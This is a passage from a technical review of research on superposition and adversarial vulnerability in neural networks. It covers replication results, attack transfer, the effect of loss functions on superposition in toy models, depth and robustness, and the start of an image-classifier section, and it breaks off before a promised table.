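The replicators trained the same kind of toy model and measured robust accuracy for one to four classes per dimension. They also ran the code that Stevinson and colleagues released. Robust accuracies are in percent.

| Classes per dimension | Paper, m = 2 | Paper, m = 5 | Released code, m = 2 | Released code, m = 5 | Replication, m = 2 | Replication, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
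| 1 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 100 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 87.2 | 80.1 | 97.0 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 59.0 | 34.3 | 66.4 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 33.5 | 11.4 | 36.7 | 18.7 | 30.1 |

The results disagree most for ten classes in five dimensions, where robust accuracy is 87.2% in the paper, 97.0% with the released code and 70.5% in the replication. Someone who saw only the released code's result would conclude that this amount of superposition is harmless, particularly as the model without superposition scores slightly lower, at 95.0%.

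The replicators trace the lower score to their stronger attack, which starts PGD from random positions, takes larger steps and restarts five times. The paper describes five restarts, but the released code didn't include them. Carlini and colleagues call a defence's source code its definitive reference, but finding this discrepancy required both the code and the description. Carlini and colleagues also advise starting from a random offset and checking that doubling the number of steps would not find more successful attacks.

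A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, so it can't explain why several of the replication's scores are higher than the paper's. For m = 2, the replicators suggest that longer training is the reason, since they trained for 20,000 steps and Stevinson and colleagues trained for 5,000. With six classes in two dimensions, robust accuracy rose from 31.0% to 50.4%. Longer training would also bring the models without superposition closer to the exact rule, which is consistent with their rise to 100% and 97.3%.

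Because the replicators changed the attack and the training together, no single cell of the table isolates either effect. Four runs per model would separate them, with short and long training each tested with the weak and the strong attack. If a network with the same number of classes and dimensions becomes much more robust just by training longer, then classes per dimension is an incomplete measure of how vulnerable it is to attack.

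The link between crowding and vulnerability holds when the attack changes, and in one place it is clearer under the stronger attack. In the replication, robust accuracy falls at every step for both widths, whereas with the released code it rises slightly at m = 5 between one and two classes per dimension. By four classes per dimension, robust accuracy has fallen sharply in all six columns, to below 37%.

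The paper's result on how bottleneck width affects robustness at a given level of crowding does not replicate. In the paper, the wider model is more robust at two, three and four classes per dimension, by 11 to 28 points. In the replication, it is less robust at two classes per dimension, equally robust at three and more robust at four. No particular percentage in this table can be treated as a property of superposition, either. Second Look Research trained a set of image classifiers, *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability*, to replicate another part of the paper. In its notes to them, the group cautions that where its numbers and the paper's differ, "neither is automatically the error".

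### Attacks that also work on a second model

The remaining claim is about transfer, where an attack built against one model also fools another. Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks transfer because models trained on similar data arrange their features in similar ways.

They prove that two models share the same best attacks if one is a rotated or reflected copy of the other. If Q is the rotation, the second model has encoder QE and class vectors Qd, and its best attack points along

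(QE)ᵀQ(dₜ − dₛ) = Eᵀ(dₜ − dₛ)

since QᵀQ is the identity. But two such models also compute identical scores for every input, by the same cancellation, so they are the same classifier with different internal coordinates. It would be strange if an attack on one failed on the other. What needed an experiment was whether separately trained models come close to this.

It depends strongly on correlations in the data. Stevinson and colleagues compared uncorrelated inputs, inputs whose classes were active in pairs, and inputs with a global pattern of correlation. In the replication's account of the global pattern, the classes form a ring and neighbours on the ring tend to be active together. The first version gives the geometric similarity between models with different seeds, which is about 1 when their arrangements match:

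| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as similarity increased. In the smallest case, it helps explain this that six classes can be arranged around a circle in 60 orders, treating rotations and reflections as the same. Without correlations, training favors none of these orders, so two models would agree about once in 60 attempts. A ring of correlations pushes every model toward the same order.

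The comparison lacks a baseline for the attack itself. Any attack from class 1 to class 3 tends to lower input 1 and raise input 3, which alone moves any accurate model toward class 3, whatever its geometry. This may be why some attacks transferred even between models trained on uncorrelated data, at rates of up to 39% with a budget of 0.5 in the first version. A simple control would change only the source and target inputs, keep the total length of the perturbation the same, and count how often this fools the second model. Only the transfer above that rate would be due to shared interference.

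The replicators saw both similarity and transfer rise with correlation, as in the paper. Their figures for paired and global inputs differed from the paper's, which they attributed to different parameter choices. They also found that paired classes don't always end up at right angles, the arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found correlated features tend to take. With enough dimensions, paired classes stayed nearly at right angles, but in a tight bottleneck they moved closer together as the pairing grew stronger, until each pair shared a single direction. Two classes that share a direction get almost the same score, so a very small change to the input would be enough to swap one for the other.

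## How the loss function decides whether a toy model shows superposition

Any comparison between a model with superposition and one without it assumes that the first model has it. In a copying model, inspecting the weights is enough to check this. It is harder to tell whether a network has *computation in superposition*, which means that it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. A low loss is not enough to show this. Researchers may infer that a network uses some neurons for more than one function if its loss is lower than it could achieve with one function per neuron, but in 2025 this inference turned out to be wrong for a much-discussed toy model. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

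### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a small network on which to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. They trained one to compute

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, using a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons. A residual connection carries the input around the neurons and adds it to the output, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU(xᵢ) part. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. They kept the name separate from computation in superposition because they suspected that the two might differ.

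The baseline was a naive solution that dedicates one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the squared error is ReLU(x)², which averages 1/6. Half the inputs are ignored, so the naive loss is 1/12, or about 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06, the loss it would have if its 50 neurons computed 64 functions and ignored the rest. Its weights also treated all 100 inputs much alike, which was consistent with it computing all 100 functions.

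### The mixing matrix

The advantage came from the residual connection, as Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The original network first assigns each input a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and it reads each output along the same direction. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each input with faint traces of the other 99, and the neurons have to correct for those traces too. Their actual target is

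y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M, the mixing matrix, holds the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on these labels, which let them choose M freely. As they increased the size of M's entries from zero, the loss fell almost linearly, then rose when the entries became large. A random symmetric M gave nearly the same losses as the original embedding. With M set to zero, the network did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.

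Braun and colleagues had suspected that the residual connection only helped training find a good solution. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network on mixed labels and then on clean ones. If the network had learned a good way to compute 100 functions, it should have kept its advantage. Instead, the loss immediately rose to the naive level or above.

The weights were also evidence that the trained network uses M. The directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the space spanned by the top 50 eigenvectors of M, those with positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor.) Bhagat and colleagues then built a network without training it, by splitting a matrix derived from M into two factors, one of which had no negative entries. This network also beat the naive loss,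 and its loss curve had a similar shape. But it beat the naive loss over a narrower range of mixing strengths, and it had a higher loss and less sparse weights than the trained network. They concluded that they had found what the trained network exploits but had not fully explained how.

### Why extra work lowers the loss

A short calculation helps explain why a network does better when it has more to compute. If only one input is active, with a positive value v, the output is v times one column of a 100-by-100 matrix B. Because every signal passes through 50 neurons, B has rank at most 50 and can reproduce at most 50 independent directions.

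With clean labels, B should equal the identity matrix, which has 100 equally important directions. Any matrix of rank 50 differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is the naive loss. So when one input is active at a time, no 50-neuron network of this kind can achieve a lower squared error than the naive baseline, with or without superposition.

Mixing changes the target to the identity plus M, whose directions are no longer equally important. The network can keep the 50 largest directions and drop the 50 smallest, and each dropped direction adds less to the loss than it did before. If the network did exactly this for a random symmetric M and output zero for negative inputs, its loss would fall from 0.083 without mixing to a minimum of about 0.063 when the entries of M have a typical size of 0.03, then rise to 0.075 at a size of 0.05. The trained networks' loss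 also fell and then rose, and their best loss was roughly the same. The calculation is an estimate because it ignores limits that the ReLU places on which directions the network can keep.

The estimate also helps explain the choice of 1,000 dimensions. At that width, the entries of M are about 0.032 in size, close to the most favourable value. Braun and colleagues write that they chose the width because the trained network beat the naive baseline there, and narrower versions did worse. They had therefore unknowingly adjusted the amount of mixing until the baseline lost, although Bhagat and colleagues call the match a coincidence.

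When at least a fifth of the inputs were active, trained networks devoted one neuron to each of half the functions and barely responded to the rest. They still beat the naive solution, for another mundane reason. Bhagat and colleagues matched this result by hand by adding a constant offset to the outputs that the naive solution ignores, which approximates their average value.

In both cases the network beat the naive baseline for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The baseline represented one way of not using superposition, but the researchers took it as the best any network could do without superposition. A better baseline would have been the lowest loss attainable without superposition on the labels used in training, including the mixing.

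### Many small errors or a few large ones

Without the mixing, the network computes half its functions, so it still has no superposition. The remaining obstacle is squared error. Linda and Phil (2026), in *MSE loss does not generate superposition*, argue that this loss does not favor superposition when the network's outputs are a linear readout of its hidden layer.

Take three features and two dimensions, with exactly one feature active at a time and equal to 1. The network can arrange the features as a triangle, let two of them share a dimension, or drop one. With the best readout for each arrangement, the errors are:

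- **Triangle:** every output is wrong by 1/3, whichever feature is active.
- **Shared dimension:** two outputs are wrong by 1/2 when either of the sharing features is active, and the third feature causes no error.
- **Dropped feature:** one output is wrong by 1 when the dropped feature is active, and there is no other error.

The table raises each error to a power, adds up the outputs and averages over the three possible inputs.

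| Arrangement | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 2.5 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Shared dimension | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Dropped feature | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under squared error, all three arrangements have a loss of exactly 1/3. The loss favours concentrating the error in one feature when the power is below 2, and spreading it out when the power is above 2.

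Linda and Phil checked this tie in small cases and suspected, correctly, that it holds for every arrangement that uses all the dimensions, provided that one feature is active at a time. For n features in m dimensions, the best linear readout recovers the m directions that the hidden layer preserved and loses the other n − m, so the average squared error is (n − m)/n for any such arrangement. They found a higher loss for random directions only because they used a simple readout that isn't the best one for those directions.

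When there is a tie, even a weak additional pressure can decide the outcome. Linda saw this when training networks to hold more small circuits than they had neurons. Noise in the inputs favored spreading each circuit over fewer neurons, and Linda expected a compromise between limiting the noise and keeping the circuits distinct. Instead, the networks used close to the minimum number of neurons per circuit and lost their superposition.

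Linda and Phil also trained very small linear networks, five times for each combination of size and loss. With one active feature, squared error produced no consistent arrangement, and feature directions often nearly coincided. Using the fourth power of the error instead kept them apart. Cross-entropy, the loss used for the toy classifier, gave arguably the clearest superposition, but it requires a single right answer. A version that scores each feature as a separate yes-or-no question worked for three features in two dimensions. With four or five features, it represented two and dropped the others.

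The copying model of Elhage and colleagues shows superposition even though its loss is squared error. That model applies a ReLU after the readout, which removes negative interference. In compressed computation, the ReLU comes before the readout, so nothing removes the interference between outputs.

### Superposition under the fourth power

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) returned to the task of computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. They removed the residual connection and trained on the average fourth power of the error (L⁴ loss) rather than squared error (L² loss). They credit the idea of changing the loss to a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original model.

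With squared error, the network computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest, while with L⁴ loss it computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, measures how unevenly the error is spread. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half share it equally, and 0 if all features have the same error. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

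The naive solution's L⁴ loss was about 28 times that of the trained network, and adding an offset only reduced this to 26 times. Beating this baseline would not have been convincing by itself after the history of compressed computation, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network achieves its lower loss. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output changed to the second feature in every case they tried. They also built a network by hand from a designed assignment of features to neurons and three adjustable numbers, and its loss was about 1.12 times the trained network's.

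This network does worse than the naive solution under squared error. Its output for a single active feature averages 81% of the correct value, and a matrix of rank 50 can't return that much of all 100 features without leaking into other outputs. For one active input with value 1, the rank limit implies a total squared error of at least 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the naive solution. Most of that error comes from leakage of about 0.08 into each of the 99 inactive outputs. The fourth power of 0.08 is about 0.00004, so these leaks add little to the L⁴ loss, while the naive solution is penalised heavily for missing whole functions.

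Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's plotted comparison doesn't show this reversal because it measures each feature's squared error only on inputs where that feature is positive, leaving out errors on inputs where the feature should be zero. Their figures show that L⁴ training gives all the features similar squared error on the inputs they measured, but not that it lowers squared error overall.

### The same networks against a random code

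A larger set of experiments shows how much the apparent benefit of L⁴ training depends on the baseline. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained 400 small networks, varying the loss, width, number of features and sparsity. For each network, they calculated how many features could be active before linear rules stopped reliably detecting every feature. A value of 4.5 means that these rules work for every feature when up to four are active, but fail for at least one feature when five are active.

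The table gives their results for networks with twice as many features as neurons. The last column is for random feature directions without any training.

| Neurons | Squared error | L⁴ loss | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Compared with random directions, L⁴ training adds only one to two active features, and its relative advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. Comparing only the two trained networks would exaggerate the benefit. L⁴ loss does four to ten times better than squared error, but most of that gap reflects how badly squared error does on this measure, which depends on the worst feature. Squared error leaves some features with very short directions, which combinations of the others can easily imitate.

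Borobia and colleagues make a similar point about a popular measure of geometry, the average leakage between features relative to the theoretical minimum. At 50 neurons, L⁴ networks come within 0.1% of the minimum, but random directions come within 2%, so leakage near the minimum is weak evidence that training arranged the features well.

### Scoring only the active feature

Squared error can also produce superposition in a linear network if the loss ignores most of the outputs. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the ReLU from the copying model and gave it 100 features and two dimensions. Each training input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and other features could be present with values up to 0.1. The loss was the squared error of the target's output alone, so false activations in other outputs did not increase it.

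Roe and Goldstein tested the result by activating one feature at a time and checking whether its output was the largest. In the example they show, it was for 31 of the 100 features. They could easily get more than 50 when no other features were present during training. They present this as a counterexample to the common assumptions that features need almost perpendicular directions and that superposition needs a nonlinearity applied to each output.

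Commenters objected that the loss makes the task too easy. A network has to store features and also read them back with little interference, and one commenter reported that similar losses tried at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had made the problem unrealistically simple. One of the authors agreed that the experiment works only because the loss selects the target, but thought that real networks might handle heavy interference effectively.

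The objection is strongest when only the target is active. The model then returns ‖Wₜ‖² xₜ for target t, so any set of directions with length 1 has zero loss, even 100 identical directions that would make it impossible to tell the features apart. This loss therefore does not reward keeping features distinct. Any differences between the directions come from the random starting weights or from interference from other active features.

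Roe and Goldstein compare their loss to cross-entropy, which also depends only on the probability of the correct class. But raising any other class's score lowers that probability, so cross-entropy does penalise false activations. Their experiment still shows that whether a linear network can have superposition depends on the loss, but it is weaker evidence about superposition that a later layer could use.

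### Training loss and evaluation loss in a robustness test

These studies didn't measure robustness, but their results matter for robustness comparisons because the loss has two roles in those comparisons. The training loss shapes the network, including whether it has superposition, and the evaluation loss determines how much each kind of damage counts. Researchers often use the same loss for both, but they can use different ones.

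Suppose an attack shifts ten outputs of one network by 0.1 each and a single output of another network by 0.3. The squared error is slightly higher for the first network (0.10 versus 0.09), but the L⁴ loss is about eight times higher for the second (0.0081 versus 0.0010). Interference tends to spread damage over many outputs, so evaluating with L⁴ loss instead of squared error could make superposition look safer, even with identical weights and attacks.

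An experimenter can separate the effects of the training loss and the evaluation loss by training one network with squared error and another with L⁴ loss, then scoring each network under both losses. The experimenter should rerun the attack for each evaluation loss, because the input change that most increases squared error may not be the one that most increases L⁴ loss. If the L⁴-trained network were more vulnerable under both losses, the choice of evaluation loss could not explain its greater vulnerability.

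The two 50-neuron networks that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained would suit this test well. They have the same width, task and data, so neither capacity nor sparsity could account for a difference between them, as either could in the earlier toy-model comparisons. However, the network trained with squared error ignores half its inputs, and raising an ignored input counts as damage only if the experimenter recomputes the correct output for the attacked input. The network also spreads its error about as evenly with a loss exponent of 2.5 as with 8, so varying the exponent further would not produce a curve of vulnerability against superposition like the one from 2022.

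## Depth: a model without superposition that is still vulnerable

The toy networks discussed so far have at most one layer of ReLUs, and no later layer uses their output. In a deeper network, later layers take earlier layers' output as input, so an error can grow, disappear or change the final answer. Depth might make superposition more harmful, but it might also make a network without superposition vulnerable, which would undermine the use of such a network as a robust baseline. Calculations below without a named source were done for this report.

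### Does interference compound from layer to layer?

Gorton and Lewis argue that vulnerability "compounds across layers" because false activations from one layer can exploit overlapping features in the next. Their toy experiments can't test this, since the copying network has no second layer for false activations to enter.

An attack can grow or shrink as it passes through a stack of pentagon models, where each model has five features in two dimensions and its output is the next model's input. If the biases keep every ReLU open, each layer multiplies a small attack by 2.5, so three layers multiply it by about 16. If instead all the features are absent and every bias is −0.1, an attack of length 0.18 on the first feature, using the 2022 method, falsely raises that feature's output to 0.18 after the first layer, 0.08 after the second and 0 after the third.

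The error dies out because the attack depends on a coordinated change to all five inputs. The first layer turns that change into one weakly active feature, which the second layer treats as an ordinary sparse input. For the error to grow, the false activations would also have to line up with the overlaps in the second layer. An attacker can search for inputs that achieve this, but can't adjust each layer's input separately. The example exaggerates the filtering, since the same biases also shrink real features at every layer. A trained network would need larger weights to preserve those features, and the larger weights would also preserve some false activations.

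Even if vulnerability grew with depth, superposition might not be the reason. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs networks whose sensitivity to their input grows exponentially with depth. The construction needs only two dimensions and extends to any width by adding dimensions that don't interact with the first two, so extra width doesn't improve the worst case. The weights are specially chosen, and trained networks may be much less sensitive. Still, a test of compounding needs a reference model as deep as the model with superposition.

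### Addition with angles

The first version of *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* includes a deeper network that Stevinson and colleagues describe as free of superposition. They left this case out of the revised paper, which mostly covers their toy classifier and image models. The network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, meaning it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

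Each number enters as a one-hot list, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 in the other 112. A linear encoder maps the two lists to 100 dimensions. A multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers with ReLUs) with three hidden layers then computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

The trained network represents numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113, and the encoder stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The network uses about seven frequencies, so each number has about 14 features. These features fit at right angles to each other in 100 dimensions, so the network counts as having no superposition.

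The later layers then add the angles, using the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a similar one for the sine. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the score for an answer is the sum, over all seven frequencies, of the cosine of the difference between the total angle and the answer's own angle. The right answer matches at every frequency and scores 7. The cosines for a wrong answer largely cancel, so it scores about 0 on average.

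### How a small change flips the answer

An attacker can corrupt these angles in four steps:

1. The attacker picks a frequency k and changes all 113 entries of a list in a wave pattern, adding (2s/113) cos(2πkj/113 − φ) to entry j.
2. The encoder multiplies the entries by its own cosines and sines at that frequency and adds up the results. The wave lines up with these weights, so the tiny changes combine into a shift of size s in the direction φ. The L2 norm of the wave is only about 0.13s.
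3. The attacker does the same at the other frequencies and for the second number, choosing shifts that move the total angles toward those of a wrong answer.
4. The later layers add the corrupted angles correctly, and the wrong answer gets the highest score.

For instance, a shift of 1 at one frequency equals the radius of the circle on which the angles lie, but it changes each entry by at most 0.018.

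In the idealised network, the right answer leads a typical wrong one by 7 points. The best attack closes that gap at about 40 points per unit of L2 norm, so an attack of about 0.18 is enough. For the easiest wrong answers, about 0.11 should do. These estimates are close to what Stevinson and colleagues found for PGD:

| Change to the input | Size of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| PGD | 0.17 |
| Constructed from the mechanism | 0.22 |
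| Single index | 0.97 |
| L∞ noise | 2.04 |
| Uniform | 6.20 |

The constructed attack is only about 30% larger than PGD's, so corrupted frequencies probably account for most of what PGD exploits. A change to a single entry has to be about 1, because raising another number's entry to 1 makes the input an equal mixture of two numbers. Adding the same amount to every entry does almost nothing, since each wave sums to zero over the 113 positions, which probably explains why the uniform change had to be so large.

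A simple rule that reads each number from the largest entry in its one-hot list would withstand any L2 change below 0.71, half the distance between two such lists. PGD needed a change about a quarter that size to make the network fail, so the network is much more fragile than the task requires.

All of these attacks use inputs unlike those the network was trained on. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of one-hot lists, and none contains a fractional entry. Training never penalised the network for how it handled inputs between these pairs. The copying models did train on inputs that vary continuously, so the fragility here may partly reflect a gap in the training data that a less artificial task wouldn't have.

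### Transfer and certified training

Attacks on one such network never fooled another that used different frequencies. This follows from the algebra because an encoder that weights its inputs at one frequency sums a wave at a different frequency to exactly zero, so an attack built from frequencies the second network doesn't use has no effect on it.

A more informative test would compare networks that share some frequencies, since transfer should rise with the number they share. Such pairs should be easy to find. If each network used seven of the 56 available frequencies, chosen at random, about 63% of pairs would share at least one.

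Stevinson and colleagues also tried certified training, which trains a network so that its answers can be proved to hold under every input change within a budget. At a budget of 0.005, the share of inputs counted as robust rose from 0% to 85%. The 0% looks inconsistent with the attack sizes above, because a change of 0.005 is far too small to flip an answer in the idealised network, whether the limit is on the L2 norm or on each entry. The 0% probably means that the proof method could not guarantee any of the ordinary network's answers, rather than that an attacker could change all of them. Certified training can therefore give a network of this kind some guaranteed robustness, though only against very small changes.

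### Which features count?

Whether this network shows that vulnerability can occur without superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If every input entry is a feature, as in the copying model, then the encoder represents 113 features per number in about 14 dimensions, or about eight per dimension, and they overlap heavily.

The revised paper's definition of superposition also requires that a decoder can recover the features. The 226 input entries in 100 dimensions appear to fit this definition, at least on one-hot inputs. The sines and cosines do not, because there are only about 28 of them, fewer than the number of dimensions.

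In the idealised network, an attack toward a typical wrong answer can be 4.0 times smaller than the 0.71 limit. Compression accounts for a factor of √(113/14), or about 2.8, which is the row length that governed attacks on the copying model. Addition accounts for the remaining factor of √2, because the attacker can move each number's angle only halfway, and the network adds the two errors.

So most of this network's fragility comes from something very like superposition, with the input entries as the overlapping features. The factor of √2 is harder to attribute to superposition, because it would remain even if the encoder were replaced by the sines and cosines themselves. In a network that added ten numbers, it would grow to √10, or about 3.2. The absence of superposition therefore doesn't guarantee robustness once a network combines its features, although this example shows less of that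 effect than it first appears to.

Training the perceptron directly on the 28 sines and cosines, and attacking those inputs, would remove the compression. If small attacks still worked, the vulnerability would have to come from the later computation.

Researchers comparing robustness can't assume that a deep reference model is robust just because its features are at right angles. They have to attack it and report its score. If its own computation makes it fragile, dividing by that score could make the effect of superposition look smaller than it is.

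Stevinson and colleagues also conjecture that in larger networks, interference in early layers could pass errors to later circuits like this one. Superposition in one layer could then cause errors in a later layer without superposition. That would be a weaker form of compounding than the one Gorton and Lewis describe, because the later layers would not need overlapping features of their own.

### The argument over deep, narrow networks

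One critic of the 2022 study used depth to argue against the superposition account altogether. If narrow layers need more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. The critic cited *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) as finding the exact opposite.

Xander Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, saw no reason why deep, narrow networks should have more superposition. Davies would expect similar amounts in two networks that learn the same features and have the same number of neurons. Davies also asked how the rival theory of fragile patterns in the data explains the result. The question is fair, since that theory doesn't obviously favor either shape of network.

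The critic answered that much depends on whether superposition is a property of a whole network or of a single layer. If a layer has to carry a fixed amount of information about an input, a narrow layer must carry more per neuron than a wide one.

Either could be right, depending on how features are distributed across the layers. The table compares two networks with the same number of weights, not counting biases or the input and output layers.

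| | 4 layers of 200 neurons | 16 layers of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Neurons | 800 | 1,600 |
| Features per dimension if every layer carries the same 300 features | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Features per dimension if 1,200 features are spread evenly over the layers | 1.5 | 0.75 |

At a fixed number of weights, the deeper network has narrower layers but more neurons in total. Superposition doubles, as the critic expected, if every layer has to carry the same features, but it halves if each feature appears in only one layer. Davies's condition of equal numbers of neurons can't hold here, because two networks with the same number of weights but different widths always have different numbers of neurons.

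The critic's assumption is probably more accurate for the networks that Huang and colleagues tested, because their residual connections let features persist from layer to layer. But deep networks also discard information they no longer need, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure features or superposition.

### What Huang and colleagues found

Huang and colleagues trained and attacked more than 1,200 image classifiers. In one part of the study, they varied how a network divides a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. They measured the depth share as the number of blocks divided by the sum of the blocks and the widening factors, which set the number of channels. Robust accuracy rose until the depth share reached about 0.7 and then fell rapidly.

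A standard wide network with 12 blocks and a widening factor of 10 in each of its three stages has a depth share of 0.29. One of the recommended designs has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15, for a share of 0.7. Deeper, narrower networks were more robust than shallower, wider ones up to a share of 0.7, beyond which robustness fell. The superposition account would predict this fall, though extremely narrow networks may simply be hard to train.

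The comparison only partly meets the critic's conditions. Huang and colleagues matched networks by computation, not by parameters or clean accuracy. However, parameters and computation grow together when the distribution of blocks and channels over the stages stays the same, and their four recommended networks all have between 3.6 and 3.8 million parameters per billion operations. The parameter counts were therefore probably close to equal in the sweep over depth share, but not in the comparison with standard wide networks, which have nearly twice as many parameters.

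The effect is also fairly small. Better proportions raised robust accuracy by about two percentage points, while the attacks lowered the accuracy of a standard wide network from about 85% to 52%. When Huang and colleagues varied depth alone or width alone, they found no substantial correlation with robustness. How a network distributed its blocks and channels over the three stages mattered more, and the most robust networks had fewer of both in the last stage.

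A larger problem for the critic's argument is that every network in the study went through adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues found that such training tended to reduce the number of features in narrow networks and increase it in wide ones. A deep, narrow network might therefore have lost much of its superposition by the time Huang and colleagues attacked it. Its greater robustness would then fit the superposition account well.

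### Later results on width and depth

Studies already disagreed in 2022 about how depth affects robustness. Huang and colleagues cite one study that found deeper models more robust, another that found no clear relationship, and a third that found width helped but depth helped only under certain initialisations. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that adversarially trained networks can become more robust with fewer parameters, and that reducing width worked slightly better than reducing depth.

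Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) measured class stability, roughly the average distance from an input to the point where the predicted class changes. In four-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, stability rose steadily with width. The superposition account would predict this if the number of features stayed the same, but the wider networks also had more parameters.

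The eight-layer networks at first seemed to contradict this, because stability fell with width among the narrowest ones. The paper attributes the fall to differences in training time. Narrow networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, while the widest needed two. With uniform training, stability rose with width across the whole range.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) attacked five models of different depths that detect malicious network traffic, and also suggests that depth makes models more vulnerable by giving attackers "richer gradient pathways to exploit". But all three attacks follow gradients, so the shallower models might only look robust because of gradient masking. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help separate the two explanations.

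Theory also gives no simple rule for how width affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in extremely wide networks, stopping training early gives the best possible rate of adversarial error for the problem it studies. The smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly has an adversarial error that grows without limit. Two equally wide networks can therefore differ greatly in robustness depending on when training stopped.

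*GRAPE* (2026), which proposes a method for growing compact robust networks during training, describes the relationship between capacity and robustness as complex, with parameters, computation, width, depth and the allocation of channels as separate influences. That seems a fair summary of current knowledge. The critic's claim that deep, narrow networks are more robust holds for some adversarially trained image classifiers within a certain range, but it isn't a general rule, so it can't count heavily against superposition.

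### What the two networks need to have in common

To learn about superposition by comparing a deep network with a shallow one, researchers need to know how many features each layer represents. If the narrow network has dropped half its features, it may have no more superposition than the wide one, and its robustness wouldn't be evidence against the superposition account. Widening a network creates a similar problem, because Elhage and colleagues found that a model with more dimensions may simply learn more features.

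Giving two networks the same number of parameters helps rule out capacity as an explanation, but the networks can still differ in their number of features or neurons. Equal clean accuracy matters because a less accurate classifier may have more inputs close to a decision boundary, where a small attack is enough to change the prediction. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two networks use the same features, since they can reach it in different ways.

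The connections between layers should match too. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared residual networks with plain ones of the same depth, width and number of parameters, and the residual networks were usually more robust. As with the eight-layer networks, unequal training changed the ranking in some cases. Some residual networks reached zero training loss very quickly and then stopped changing, so they missed the part of training in which robustness normally increased the most.

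Toy models make this matching easier because the experimenter knows the features. Four networks would be enough for a first test: a shallow and a deep one with superposition, and a shallow and a deep one without it. All four should compute the same function of the same features, and the two with superposition should have the same number of features per dimension in every layer. The networks without superposition need wider layers, so the experimenter should also train versions of them with fewer weights to check whether capacity affects the result. If interference compounds with depth, as Gorton and Lewis claim, depth should raise vulnerability by a larger factor in the networks with superposition. If the factor were the same with and without superposition, interference would not be compounding.

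## From toy models to image classifiers

In a toy model, an experimenter can count the features and build a second network with room for all of them. Neither step is possible in an image classifier because its features are unknown. Three studies tried to extend the toy results to image classifiers, and each needed a substitute for the reference model without superposition. One used a wider last layer. The other two used networks trained without attacks and estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

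### A vision transformer with a narrow last layer

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. In the first version of *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on these photographs. They then froze the body of the network and trained a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, followed by a layer that computes the ten class scores. With ten dimensions, each class can have its own dimension, as in the toy classifier's reference model.

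Narrowing the bottleneck greatly reduced accuracy even without an attack, so Stevinson and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. A network that gets 54% of clean images right can't get 60% right under attack, so raw scores would mostly reflect clean accuracy. The normalised score is roughly the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack. The table gives this score, in percent, for PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel value.

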